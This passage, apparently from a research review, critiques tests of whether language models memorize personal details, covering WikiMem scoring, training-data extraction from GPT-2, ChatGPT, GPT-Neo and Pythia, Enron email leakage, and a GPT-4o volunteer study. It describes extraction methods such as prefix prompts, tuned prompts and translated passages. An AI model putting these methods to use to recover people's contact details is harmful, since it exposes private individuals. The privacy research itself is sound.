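The last figure would be alarming, particularly for the judges, if the answers were correct, but Ha and colleagues mention no check against the real birthdays and addresses. They describe the birthdays as "precise" and the email and home addresses as "consistent", but a model can give a precise birthday that is wrong or repeat the same invented address ten times. Staufer and colleagues found that models also give confident answers about people who do not exist. Most of the birthdays were probably right, since famous people's birthdays are widely published online, but many of the addresses could be invented. Ha and colleagues deleted the answers immediately, which protected the subjects but prevents anyone from checking the answers.

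The 28 public figures also cannot represent the general public. Ha and colleagues are most concerned about prominent people, who face threats because of their positions, so the choice suits their purpose.

### WikiMem and its scoring

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) presents a more careful test called WikiMem, which other work later adapted for volunteers asking about themselves. Staufer developed it to address a practical problem with the right to erasure in European law. Unlearning methods need a list of facts to remove, but people who want a model to forget them cannot know which facts about them it contains. WikiMem is meant to identify those facts for one person at a time.

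Staufer built the test in three steps:

1. He collected the properties that Wikidata uses for people and dropped any that applied to fewer than 100 of them. The remaining 243 range from occupation and spouse to blood type, hair colour and criminal convictions.
2. He wrote a plain statement for each property, such as "X is employed by Y". A language model paraphrased each statement 50 times, and a second model helped pick the ten best paraphrases. This guards against a result that depends on one particular wording.
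3. For each property, he drew 100 values at random from other people's Wikidata entries, to serve as false alternatives to the true one.

The model does not have to answer a question. Instead, the tester completes the statement with the true value and with each of the false ones, and measures how likely the model considers each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a sentence about person *h* with value *v*, made up of the tokens w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>T</sub>,

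NLL(h, v) = −Σ log p(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>).

This is the negative logarithm of the whole sentence's probability, so a lower NLL means that the model finds the sentence more likely.

Ranking the candidates by NLL alone would not work well. "Paris" would beat "Heraklion" for most people, simply because Paris appears in more sentences about births. The name would also distort the ranking, since a Greek name makes any Greek town more likely. Staufer's score has a correction for each problem:

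s(h, v) = [NLL(h<sub>0</sub>, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h<sub>0</sub>, v) − NLL(h̃, v)].

Here h<sub>0</sub> is a generic subject, "This person", so the first bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes when the sentence uses the real name instead. The names h̃ are scrambled versions that only look similar to the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The second bracket measures how much more likely the value becomes with these scrambled names, averaged over all of them. The number α sets the strength of this second correction, and Staufer used α = 1.

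Staufer counts a fact as memorized if the true value scores higher than every false one. With 100 different false values, this would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time.

### A worked example

Vorrinaki has no Wikidata entry, but a tester who knew her birthplace could score it the same way. This example uses three false alternatives instead of 100, and all the numbers are invented. The NLLs cover only the town because the words before it, "Eleni Vorrinaki was born in", are the same for every candidate.

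| Town | "This person" | Eleni Vorrinaki | Scrambled names, average | First bracket | Second bracket | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Athens | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Chania | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Heraklion | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

For a generic person, Paris is the most likely birthplace. Vorrinaki's name makes all three Greek towns more likely, and Chania, another town in Crete, would narrowly rank first if the test used only the first bracket. But the scrambled names also make Chania much more likely, so most of its advantage comes from how the name looks. After the second correction, Heraklion ranks first, so the test counts her birthplace as memorized.

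Heraklion wins even though Athens has the lowest NLL with her name, 3.0 compared with 4.0 for Heraklion. If asked to choose between these towns, the model would probably answer Athens. WikiMem can therefore detect a link between a name and a fact even when the link is too weak for the model to give that fact as its answer.

The example also reveals something odd about the formula. The generic NLL appears once in each bracket with opposite signs, so when α = 1 it cancels out:

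s(h, v) = average NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v).

For Heraklion, that is 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5. The correction for a generic person does not affect the final score, which depends only on how the real name compares with its scrambled versions.

Staufer also measures how clearly the true value wins. Each candidate has a margin, which is its score minus the best score among the others. The margins are 0.7 for Heraklion, −0.7 for Chania, −1.1 for Athens and −1.8 for Paris. The strength is the number of standard deviations by which the winner's margin exceeds the average margin:

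z = (0.7 − (−0.725)) / 0.912 ≈ 1.6.

This number can't exceed about 1.7 with four candidates but can reach 10 with 101, so strengths can be compared only between tests with the same number of candidates.

### Well-known and lesser-known subjects

Staufer tested language models on facts about 200 people from Wikidata, 100 with a high web presence and 100 with a low one. He judged web presence by the page views and length of a person's Wikipedia article and the number of languages it appears in. WikiMem covers 243 properties, but this experiment used only the five most common: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each fact had 11 phrasings, a plain statement and ten paraphrases.

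Every model had a higher average memorization rate for well-known subjects than for lesser-known ones. The rates were 38.8 and 22.4 percent for LLaMA 3.1-8B, and 29.0 and 13.5 percent for Mistral-7B. The table gives the results for lesser-known subjects and, for both groups, the number of people out of 100 for whom the test found no memorized facts.

| Model | Rate, lesser-known (%) | No facts found, lesser-known | No facts found, well-known |
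|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4 | 31 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7 | 7 | 0 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5 | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3 | 9 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 22.4 | 3 | 1 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 13.5 | 23 | 3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9 | 46 | 13 |

Larger models did not always have higher rates. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA had a lower rate for lesser-known subjects than the 8-billion one. But strength rose with size, from 2.73 for the smallest Pythia to 3.77 for the largest LLaMA, so the larger models seem to have linked a similar number of facts to names, but more firmly. Mistral-Small had low rates despite its 24 billion parameters. Staufer questioned it directly about five of the lesser-known people, giving it hints from their Wikipedia pages, and got only generalities. He suspects its developers filtered or deduplicated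 the training data more heavily.

The rates fell in every model when up to four other facts about the person were added to the statement. In the *Hubble* experiments, extra details instead helped a model recall planted biographies. This may be because those details came from the training text itself, while Staufer's were stock sentences assembled from Wikidata. His scoring could also contribute. If the added facts make the right answer easy to guess for any name, the model also does better with the scrambled names, and the gap between them and the real name shrinks.

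### How the counting rule changes the rate

Suppose Heraklion came first in 8 of the 11 phrasings about Vorrinaki. A tester could score that fact as 73 percent, as zero because three phrasings failed, or as 100 percent because at least one succeeded.

Staufer calls his rule strict but describes it in two ways. In one, the rate is the percentage of phrasings that put the true value first. In the other, a fact counts only if all 11 phrasings do. The published numbers fit the first description better. If all 11 were required, each person's rate over five properties would be zero or at least 20 percent. Pythia-6.9B had memorized something about 93 of the 100 lesser-known subjects, so its average would be at least 18.6 percent, but Staufer reports 11.7. The 22.4 percent for LLaMA therefore probably means that, on average, between two and three of the 11 phrasings for each fact put the true value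 first.

Staufer also tried a lenient rule, which counts a fact if any phrasing succeeds. For well-known subjects with LLaMA 3.1-8B, the rate rose from 38.8 percent to more than 80 percent for every property. He argues that the lenient rule may be closer to the law, because what matters under the GDPR is whether someone could get the data by reasonably foreseeable means, and a curious person can easily rephrase a question. The lenient rule also makes lucky successes more likely. With 11 independent tries, each with a 1 in 101 chance, a model with no information would succeed at least once about 10 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower because the phrasings are not independent, but a lenient rate still needs a higher baseline than a strict one.

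### What the 22.4 percent means

Staufer's lesser-known subjects all have Wikidata entries, so the lower figure should not be read as an estimate for ordinary people. Someone thought each subject notable enough to record, and the entry had to list the facts that the test asked about. Even a little-read Wikipedia article, with its copies on other sites, may give a model several chances to learn a birthplace, while Vorrinaki's is mentioned once.

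For most ordinary people, the true rate for these five facts is probably lower than 22.4 percent, but that figure isn't a strict upper limit. An office worker whose emails are in the Enron collection may appear in the training data more often than a minor nineteenth-century botanist with a Wikidata entry.

Another problem is that a stranger can guess most of the chosen facts from a name alone. From "Eleni Vorrinaki", a stranger can guess that she is a woman, a Greek citizen and a Greek speaker, and was probably born in Greece. Only her occupation is hard to guess. Citizenship, language and birthplace also tend to go together, so a model that has learned only that someone is Greek may get two of them right and come close on the third.

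Staufer's scrambled names are supposed to control for such clues, but they do so only if the scrambled version keeps them. "Enile Vorrinaki" still looks Cretan but no longer clearly female, while "Eleni Ikanirrov" looks female but not at all Cretan. When scrambling destroys a clue, a model can guess better from the real name without having memorized anything about the person, and the test may count that guess as a memorized fact.

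The correction can also hide facts that a model has learned. If every scrambled name still looks female, the sentence that calls the person a woman is about as likely with the scrambled names as with the real one, so the score is near zero even for a celebrity. This might help explain why the rate for sex or gender was low in the base version of LLaMA 3.1-8B and almost zero in the instruction-tuned version, although instruction tuning raised the rates for the other properties. Staufer suggests that the developers may have added safety constraints for this attribute. That is possible, but it is hard to believe that the model had no information about the gender of famous actresses.

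Even the gap between the two groups does not measure fame alone, because the test accepts any correct value when Wikidata lists several for a property. With 100 false alternatives, the chance of success by luck is about 6 percent for someone with six listed occupations and 1 percent for someone with one. Well-known people probably have more occupations and languages listed, which would widen the gap. Only a baseline of invented people with similar names would show how much of the 22.4 percent reflects memory.

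### Comparing models and removal methods

These objections matter most when someone uses a benchmark to estimate how much models reveal about the public. They matter less when comparing two models, or one model before and after a change, because the people and questions stay the same, so an unusual set of subjects affects both results.

In RWKU, one removal method trains the model to reply that it does not know the answer. For LLaMA3, this cut the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions and still contained the information. Jin and colleagues could show this only because they started with facts that the model could demonstrably reproduce. On facts about ordinary people, the scores might have been close to zero before any removal, leaving nothing to compare.

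Other researchers can test new methods on the people in RWKU. *RepSelect* (2026) removes information about the first ten people on the RWKU list and uses texts about the next ten to check that the model keeps what it should. An attacker then tries to teach the information back to the model using half of the texts about the first ten. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RWKU to models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next word. It also uses the first ten people, and it does not train the models on facts about them beforehand, because the goal is to remove what the models learned in their original training.

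Rankings of models or methods are more likely than scores to hold for obscure people. In PrivQA, GPT-4 withheld more than GPT-3.5 for both the most and the least viewed people, although both models did much worse on the least viewed. But rankings of removal methods can change between models even when the subjects stay the same. In RWKU, instructing a model to behave as if it had forgotten someone was the most effective method for LLaMA3 but had little effect on Phi-3 Mini.

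Some removal methods may not work at all for ordinary people. *RepSelect* had 801 passages about its ten celebrities, or about 80 for each, but there are only four web pages about Eleni Vorrinaki. Jin and colleagues avoided the need for such a collection by having the model write descriptions of each person and then unlearn those descriptions. A model can describe Stephen King, but it would probably invent most of the details about Vorrinaki, and unlearning those would leave any real fact about her in place.

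## Tests that start from the training text

A test built on Wikidata cannot include Eleni Vorrinaki, because she has no entry. The opposite design starts by searching a model's training data, or text the model has produced, for personal details. Anyone who appears there can become a subject, including people the tester has never heard of. The training text serves as the ground truth.

Testers obtain text from a model in two ways. In untargeted sampling, they have the model generate text with little or no prompt, then check which passages occur in the training data. This shows what the model reveals when nobody is looking for a particular person, but it gives little information about details that didn't come up. In prefix continuation, testers choose passages from the training data, give the model the words that precede a personal detail, and check whether it produces the detail. Because they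 chose the passages, they can calculate a success rate, but they need a copy of the training data.

### Letting a model write freely

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a team including Nicholas Carlini generated 600,000 passages with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. Some passages had no prompt, and others started from a few words of unrelated web text. There were too many to read, so the team ranked them by how likely they were to be memorized. The model's probabilities were a poor guide because GPT-2 also gives high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over. It worked better to look for passages to which GPT-2 gave high probability but which a file-compression program could not shrink much.

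The team inspected 1,800 of the highly ranked passages, searched the web for matches and had OpenAI check the training data. They found that 604 were memorized. Of these, 46 named individuals and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. The count of names left out people in national and international news, so the team made some attempt, in this early study, to separate public figures from everyone else.

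Those 16 passages with private contact details don't give a rate of leakage, because the team picked the passages most likely to be memorized and read only 0.3 percent of what GPT-2 wrote. GPT-2 also contained text that this method could not extract. When the team prompted it with "3.14159", it gave the first 25 digits of pi, but the prompt "pi is 3.14159" produced the first 799.

Counting the documents that contain a string can also mislead, because a single document can repeat the string many times. GPT-2 reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document, but the usernames were not necessarily rare in the training text. The team listed nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 had memorized from one document each. Every string occurred at least 10 times in its document, and one occurred 311 times. Vorrinaki's birthplace is a much harder case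 because it appears only once, in one document.

Some of the output combined memorized facts about different people. One passage described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting as the killer. Each part came from the training data, but a count of memorized strings would miss the false accusation.

Chatbots are harder to sample because developers train them to answer questions instead of continuing web pages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a team including Milad Nasr found a way to make ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo, depart from its usual behaviour. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team compared the output with a large collection of public web text. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. Over 93 percent of the memorized strings came up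 only once. The model had probably memorized far more, because a small stock of memorized text would have produced more repeats.

The team found memorized personal information in 16.9 percent of the generations it checked. The model was in an abnormal state when it produced them, so the figure does not estimate how often ordinary chats leak anything. The percentage also counts outputs rather than people. The paper gives only a rough number of people affected, "dozens of individuals".

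### Addresses and the names they belong to

In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested memorization and association separately. They used 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection to test GPT-Neo models, whose training data included the Enron emails. They measured memorization by giving the model the text that preceded an address in the training data, and association by giving it the owner's name.

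They excluded addresses at Enron itself because most of them follow the pattern first name, dot, last name. A model that has learned this pattern can construct an employee's address without having seen it.

The largest model produced 285 of the 3,238 email addresses correctly, or 8.8 percent, when it was given the 200 tokens that preceded each address in the training data. It produced only one when given a plain request such as "the email address of" followed by the name. A prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email produced 40, or 1.24 percent. Huang and colleagues had noticed this header format in the training data, and they acknowledge that using it stretches their definition of association, which assumes an attacker who has not seen that data.

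They also ran the header prompt on an equal number of addresses that were not in the training data, and the success rate fell to 0.19 percent. Most of the 40 successes therefore depended on the model's training data.

Other prompts were far less dangerous than they looked. When the prompt included five other people's addresses at the same organization, the largest model got 37 percent right, but a simple program that combined the parts of a name in common ways got 47 percent right with the same information.

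Huang and colleagues concluded that the models were "relatively safe", partly because anyone who has the words before an address can also read the address in the training data if those data are public. This holds only while the page stays online. GPT-2 had memorized some pages that their owners had since taken down, so the model had become one of the few remaining sources for them.

In *ProPILE*, Kim, Yun and colleagues designed a test in which people give a model all but one of their own details and see whether it supplies the missing one. They evaluated the method on OPT-1.3B, whose training data include the Pile. To find many people whose details were in that data, they searched the Pile and collected the names, phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses of 10,000 people, along with 10,000 family relationships and the universities of 2,000 people.

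One of their measures counts people directly. For a given number of queries *k*, it is

γ<sub>&lt;k</sub> = (number of people whose missing detail has a probability above 1/*k*) / (number of people tested).

If γ<sub>&lt;100</sub> is 0.01, then for 1 percent of the people, about 100 identical queries should be enough for the model to produce the detail. As a baseline, Kim and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to another person's detail of the same type. The true detail was more probable on average for all five types, though for universities the difference was not statistically significant.

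With five handwritten prompts, the exact-match rate for phone numbers was only 0.0047 percent. That is less than half a person in 10,000, so the rate must count something other than people. If each of the 10,000 people had five prompts with three outputs each, seven correct numbers among the 150,000 outputs would give this rate. Kim and colleagues then used 128 other people's details to tune a prompt mathematically, and the rate rose to about 1.3 percent. This tuning requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can find leakage in its own model that an outsider with handwritten questions would almost certainly miss.

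The subjects' phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses all appear in the training data with their names. Few ordinary people have published that much about themselves in one place, so most, including Vorrinaki, would not qualify as subjects.

Later work on other models and languages also found weak association. Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Given a person's name, and sometimes one other detail, the models produced the right email address at most 0.06 percent of the time and the right phone number less than 0.01 percent of the time. But all of these models are several years old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Newer models recall facts better, especially when they reason first.

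### When a string counts as a leak

*On the Privacy of LLMs*, published in May 2026, sets a stricter rule for untargeted sampling. A string that looks like an email address or phone number counts as a leak only if the tester finds it in the training data. The paper applies this rule to seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, and checks their output against a list of 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails. Each run uses 5,000 prompts, and an address counts once per run however often the model repeats it.

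The rule greatly reduces the counts. When GPT-Neo-1.3B completed sentences that invited an address, it produced an average of 1,632 distinct strings shaped like email addresses per run, of which only 27 were on the list. For phone numbers, the averages were 939 and 15. An earlier study with the same model and prompts reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers without checking them against the training data.

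GPT-J-6B produced 413 listed addresses when prompted with the opening words of real Enron emails, only slightly more than the 374 it produced from blank email headers. The real openings helped more with phone numbers, raising the average from 76 to 180.

In the pooled results from all 63 runs, leakage depended strongly on repetition. The models produced 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occur once in the training data, compared with 1,191 of the 4,422 that occur at least 50 times. The rate stayed below 1 percent up to 13 occurrences and then rose steeply. An address in an email signature can easily reach 50 occurrences, because every reply that quotes the message copies it. Few people who appear on only a handful of web pages have details that are repeated that often.

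A model can produce a verified address without having memorized it. Unlike Huang and colleagues, the paper counts addresses at Enron, and it acknowledges that a model may have constructed some of them from the usual pattern. It still treats them as leaks because a real person's address comes out either way. That makes sense for measuring exposure, but it means that 374 is not a count of memorized addresses. The phone number count could be inflated in a similar way. Colleagues' office numbers often share all but the last few digits, so a model that has learned the shared part has a fair chance of producing somebody's extension. On the other hand, the paper does not count real addresses from the rest of the Pile, so the models may have exposed more people than the figures show.

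*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) used prefix continuation on 500 documents from the Pile, 300 containing an email address and 200 a phone number. It gave Pythia models the text just before the address or number, and counted a document as leaked if at least one of 32 attempts contained the exact string and the model did not also produce it after text from an unrelated document. The second condition excludes strings so common that the model writes them anywhere.

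By this standard, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6 percent) leaked from Pythia-6.9B, the largest model. The rate was 21.3 percent for email addresses and 9.5 percent for phone numbers. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, had an overall rate of 5.6 percent. In the largest model, 35.8 percent of documents leaked when the preceding text was code, markup or configuration, compared with 12.1 percent when it was prose. Programmers' addresses recur in the files of every project that reuses their code, so programmers may be among the most exposed people who aren't famous. The prose rate is more relevant to someone like a dental assistant.

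The unrelated text does not rule out guessing, because it leaves out the owner's name along with everything else. If the real passage names the owner and her employer, a model may be able to construct her address from them, and the document would meet both conditions without any memorization. Luo and colleagues excluded such prompts, but this can also exclude memorized addresses, since a model can memorize an address that is also guessable. Huang and colleagues avoided both problems by running the same prompt on addresses that the model had never seen.

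Maricato also found no benefit from removing duplicates. Pythia-2.8B leaked in 12.8 percent of documents, and a version trained on deduplicated data leaked in 14.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Kandpal and colleagues reported a twentyfold reduction for a different dataset. The results may differ partly because Pythia's developers removed near-identical documents, which leaves an address in place if it occurs in many different documents. They also trained the deduplicated version for about one and a half passes over its smaller dataset, which may have cancelled some of the benefit. And with 500 documents, Maricato could not have detected a reduction of a few percentage points.

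### Asking in another language

A prefix continuation test normally uses the exact words of the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether those words are necessary. They took English passages from the part of the Pile drawn from ordinary web pages, each leading up to a Twitter handle, email address or phone number. Another model then translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. A web search for 600 of the translations found no copies, so the tested models had probably never seen them.

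The translations still worked, but how well depended on the model and the kind of detail. Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta trained on many languages, went from 548 correct handles with the English passages to 492 with the French ones, from 329 to 195 email addresses, and from 388 to 111 phone numbers. GPT-J, trained mostly on English, lost more, going from 1,020 to 426 handles, from 726 to 121 email addresses, and from 495 to 18 phone numbers.

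Rewording the passages reduced what the models revealed more than translating them did. When the researchers paraphrased the passages in English, the models produced a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original words. With paraphrases in another language, they produced about a tenth as many as with the original. Nazare and colleagues also compared the models' internal states and found that a faithful translation generally produced states closer to the original passage's than an English paraphrase did, except for German phone numbers. They conclude that multilingual models represent the content of a memorized passage in a form partly shared between languages.

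Guessing could explain part of the pattern, because handles and email addresses often consist of names and web addresses, which translation leaves unchanged. Phone numbers, which are hard to guess from a name, survived translation worst in every model. The study has no baseline of handles and email addresses from outside the training data, so it cannot separate guessing from recall of that data. It is also uncertain whether the Llama and Qwen models were trained on the passages, because their developers have not disclosed this. But the 111 correct phone numbers from French text are hard to attribute to guessing, unless the passages contained similar numbers.

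Nazare and colleagues write that models leak handles at far higher rates than email addresses, and email addresses at higher rates than phone numbers. That order comes from the raw counts, and it changes when the counts are divided by the number of passages tested, which was 9,005 for handles, 4,695 for email addresses and 3,000 for phone numbers. The table gives the percentage of English passages for which each model produced the correct detail.

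| Model | Handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.1 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.3 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Phone numbers leaked most often in five of the seven models, and handles in none.

### How detectors decide what is personal

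Some developers test their own models in a similar way. For the technical reports on Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025), two families of open models, Google's researchers gave each model 50 tokens from training documents and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They then ran the memorized passages through a Google detection service that grades personal information by severity. The service flagged nothing of high severity and very little of lower severity in Gemma 2's output, and nothing in Gemma 3's.

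Google warns that the service ignores context and raises many false alarms, so its figures probably overstate the problem. They could also understate it, because the service examined only passages that the model had reproduced at length. It could miss a case where the model gave someone's phone number correctly and then diverged from the original text. Google's result is therefore compatible with Maricato's 16.6 percent. Google sampled training text in general, most of which contains no phone number, while Maricato used only documents that contained an identifier and gave the model 32 chances.

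All of these tests need an automatic way to find personal details in text. For email addresses and phone numbers, a program can search for a fixed pattern, such as ten digits in the North American format. The pattern does not show whose number it is, so the program would count a clinic's reception desk and a nurse's mobile phone alike. In the GPT-2 study, people read the passages and found that half of the contact details belonged to businesses.

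Names and relationships have no fixed pattern, so testers use other models to find them. Kim and colleagues had a question-answering model look for family members and universities, kept only answers with a confidence above 0.9, and removed errors by hand. Luo and colleagues used name-recognition software and kept only passages that contained an email address, a phone number and exactly one name. The one-name rule avoids attaching a number to the wrong person, but it would discard a staff list like the one at Vorrinaki's clinic, which names several people. Luo and colleagues' method would also discard the newspaper item that gives her birthplace, because the item has no phone number or email address.

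Detectors also overlook names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. One reads "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site", followed by a sentence about a culprit. Adomite is a surname that looks like the name of a mineral. For comparison, they used 200 of the most popular American first names of the past century.

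GPT-5-mini, the best of the 12 language models, recognized 99.6 percent of the popular names and 82 percent of the ambiguous ones. GPT-5 recognized 97 percent of the popular names, 62 percent of the ambiguous ones, and only 12 percent of the names that resemble minerals. Of two specialized detection tools, Flair found 76 percent of the ambiguous names and PrivateAI found 63 percent. The same name could also be a person in one passage and a thing in the next.

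These are worst cases, because Pham and colleagues wrote the passages to be confusing. Human volunteers classified only two-thirds of the ambiguous names correctly in a selection that models often got wrong. The error rate on an ordinary web page is probably much lower. For names resembling organizations and bacteria, detectors generally did better the more often the name appeared in web searches, although the relationship was inconsistent for other kinds of names. A tester who relies on such a detector would tend to miss people with unusual names both when choosing subjects and when looking for leaks in the output.

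### Strings, documents and people

The ChatGPT study and Maricato's have nearly the same headline figures, 16.9 and 16.6 percent. The ChatGPT figure is the share of tested outputs that contained any memorized personal information. Maricato's is the share of chosen documents from which the test extracted one particular address or number. Neither is the share of people whose details a model leaks, and neither can be converted into the other.

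To count people, a tester has to decide which strings belong to whom, which is difficult even with the training data at hand. One person may have three email addresses, and a whole office may share one phone number. For someone with no database entry, the tester has to match names across pages. Huang et al. and Kim et al. could match strings to people because their sources put names and contact details together. Most of the other tests skip this step. Even a random sample of documents or addresses would not represent people equally, because someone who appears on a thousand pages is far more likely to be in it than someone who appears on four.

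The choice of passages can change the result just as much. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* uses 1,000 passages from a public benchmark, each of which occurs only once in the Pile. GPT-Neo-1.3B completed 50.7 percent of them exactly with the best generation method. Carlini and colleagues, who drew Pile passages at random, got 7 percent from a larger model with much longer prompts, so the benchmark's passages must be unusually easy to extract. They also don't have to mention a person. The 50.7 percent rate therefore doesn't show that Vorrinaki's birthplace has an even chance of coming out, even if it occurs only once in the training text.

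Almost all of this research uses GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia or OPT, because their training data are public and include the Pile. Researchers have even less choice when they need real contact details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* describes the Enron emails as the only public collection that is both rich in personal details and part of a known training set. Much of the evidence about leaked email addresses therefore comes from one company's correspondence.

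Commercial models could leak more than these models or less. They are larger, and leakage rose with size in nearly every experiment. But their developers may filter personal details out of the training data, and they train the models to refuse some requests. The ChatGPT study shows that such training can hide memorized text without removing it. Only the developer, who has the training data, could measure how much a current commercial model retains about people who appear in that data only a few times.

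## Tests in which ordinary people check answers about themselves

People know facts about themselves, such as where they were born, so they can judge a model's answers without a Wikidata entry or a copy of the training data. By 2023, Silver Keskküla had built a public website for such checks, called Have I Been Encoded (Marketplace, *What does an AI chatbot know about you?*, 2023). In the most detailed study of this kind, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 residents of the European Union tested what GPT-4o links to their names.

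Staufer and Morehouse recruited 303 participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 198 formed a general sample and 105 used AI every day. The two groups' results were so similar that the researchers combined them. The participants lived in 19 countries, 62 percent were men, and their average age was 33.

Each participant typed their full name into a tool called LMP2, chose three features from a list of 50, and entered the true answer for each. The features ranged from eye colour to criminal convictions and came from the 243 properties in WikiMem, excluding those that apply to few people, such as bowling style. LMP2 then queried GPT-4o and showed up to five candidate answers with a confidence score. If confidence was below 15 percent, it instead showed a message that it had found no meaningful associations. Participants marked whether the top answer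 was right, whether any of the others was right, whether the result felt like a privacy violation, and whether the information was online.

### From one name to 105 queries

WikiMem compares the probabilities that a model gives to complete sentences. The companies that sell access to chat models don't allow this. At most, they reveal the probabilities of words that the model itself produces. Staufer and Morehouse therefore had the model finish a sentence whose last word breaks off after two letters. If Vorrinaki chose her place of birth and typed "Heraklion", the test would run like this:

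1. Her browser cuts the answer down to "He" and sends those two letters with her name and the chosen feature.
2. The server adds 20 random two-letter fragments, such as "ka" or "ut". If the true answer starts with a digit, it uses pairs of digits instead.
3. It puts each of the 21 fragments into up to five phrasings, such as "Eleni Vorrinaki's birthplace is He". That makes 105 queries.
4. GPT-4o receives each one with an instruction to output only the corrected last word or words. It can depart from the fragment, so "ka" might lead to "Kalamata" or to "Heraklion".
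5. For each answer *v*, the server counts the queries that produced it, c(v). It also averages the probability that GPT-4o gave the answer, after subtracting the probability from the same query with "Person" in place of the name. This corrected average is p(v).

The tool then ranks the answers by

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / (highest count of any answer) + 0.05 × p(v).

With these weights, the ranking depends almost entirely on a count. The comparison with "Person" affects only p(v), so it rarely decides which answer comes first. The top answer can still be one that GPT-4o would give about anybody.

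To calculate confidence, the tool multiplies c(v) by p(v) for each of the 20 highest-ranked answers and measures how unevenly the results are spread. It calculates both the leading answer's share of the total and a standard statistic for unevenness, then reports whichever is larger. A high value means that the replies converged on one answer, which may still be wrong.

### The check on famous and invented names

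Before recruiting volunteers for the tool, Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on eight models, using 100 invented names and a set of famous people whose Wikipedia articles are long and heavily read. Every model was more confident about the famous people than about the invented names, although the difference was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most accurate on the famous people, and the three small open models were much less accurate.

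Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy for some features. On famous people's net worth, GPT-4o had an average confidence of 0.85 but was right 1 percent of the time.

Some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Staufer and Morehouse report that Grok-3 got 91 percent of famous people's phone numbers right, but also that many models just answered "+1". Their program accepted an answer if a language model scored its similarity in meaning to the true answer at 0.60 or higher. This rule could be too strict, since it rejected "doctorate" where the recorded answer was "Doctor of Philosophy". It may also have been too lenient with numbers, accepting one string of digits in place of another. GPT-4o's results for dates of birth contradict each other, because 83 percent of the selected dates matched the truth but the share of true dates it found is listed as zero.

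The invented names were meant to show how much a model can infer from a name alone. To avoid using real people's names, Staufer and Morehouse paired common first names and surnames from different countries, then discarded any pair for which Google suggested a similar name. But a name like "Giovanni Nowak" gives contradictory clues, unlike a consistently Greek name such as "Eleni Vorrinaki". A model may be less confident about the invented names partly because they are confusing, not only because they are absent from its training data. This makes them a weak baseline for the volunteers. Confidence scores for the volunteers mostly fell between those for famous and invented names.

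### What GPT-4o got right

GPT-4o's top answer was correct 45 percent of the time, and at least 60 percent of the time for 11 of the 50 features. The results for individual features are much less consistent than PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) suggested when it reported that models produce accurate information about everyday users "with striking consistency".

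The table compares some of them with GPT-4o's results for famous people. The last two columns are measured slightly differently because volunteers judged only the top answer, while for the famous people a program checked every answer that passed a cutoff.

| Feature | Volunteers who chose it | Correct for volunteers (%) | Correct for famous people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94 | 99 |
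| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84 | 88 |
| Native language | 56 | 77 | 92 |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72 | 92 |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72 | 79 |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62 | 89 |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38 | 70 |
| Spouse's name | 6 | 17 | 75 |
| Occupation | 30 | 7 | 61 |
| Handedness | 17 | 6 | 13 |
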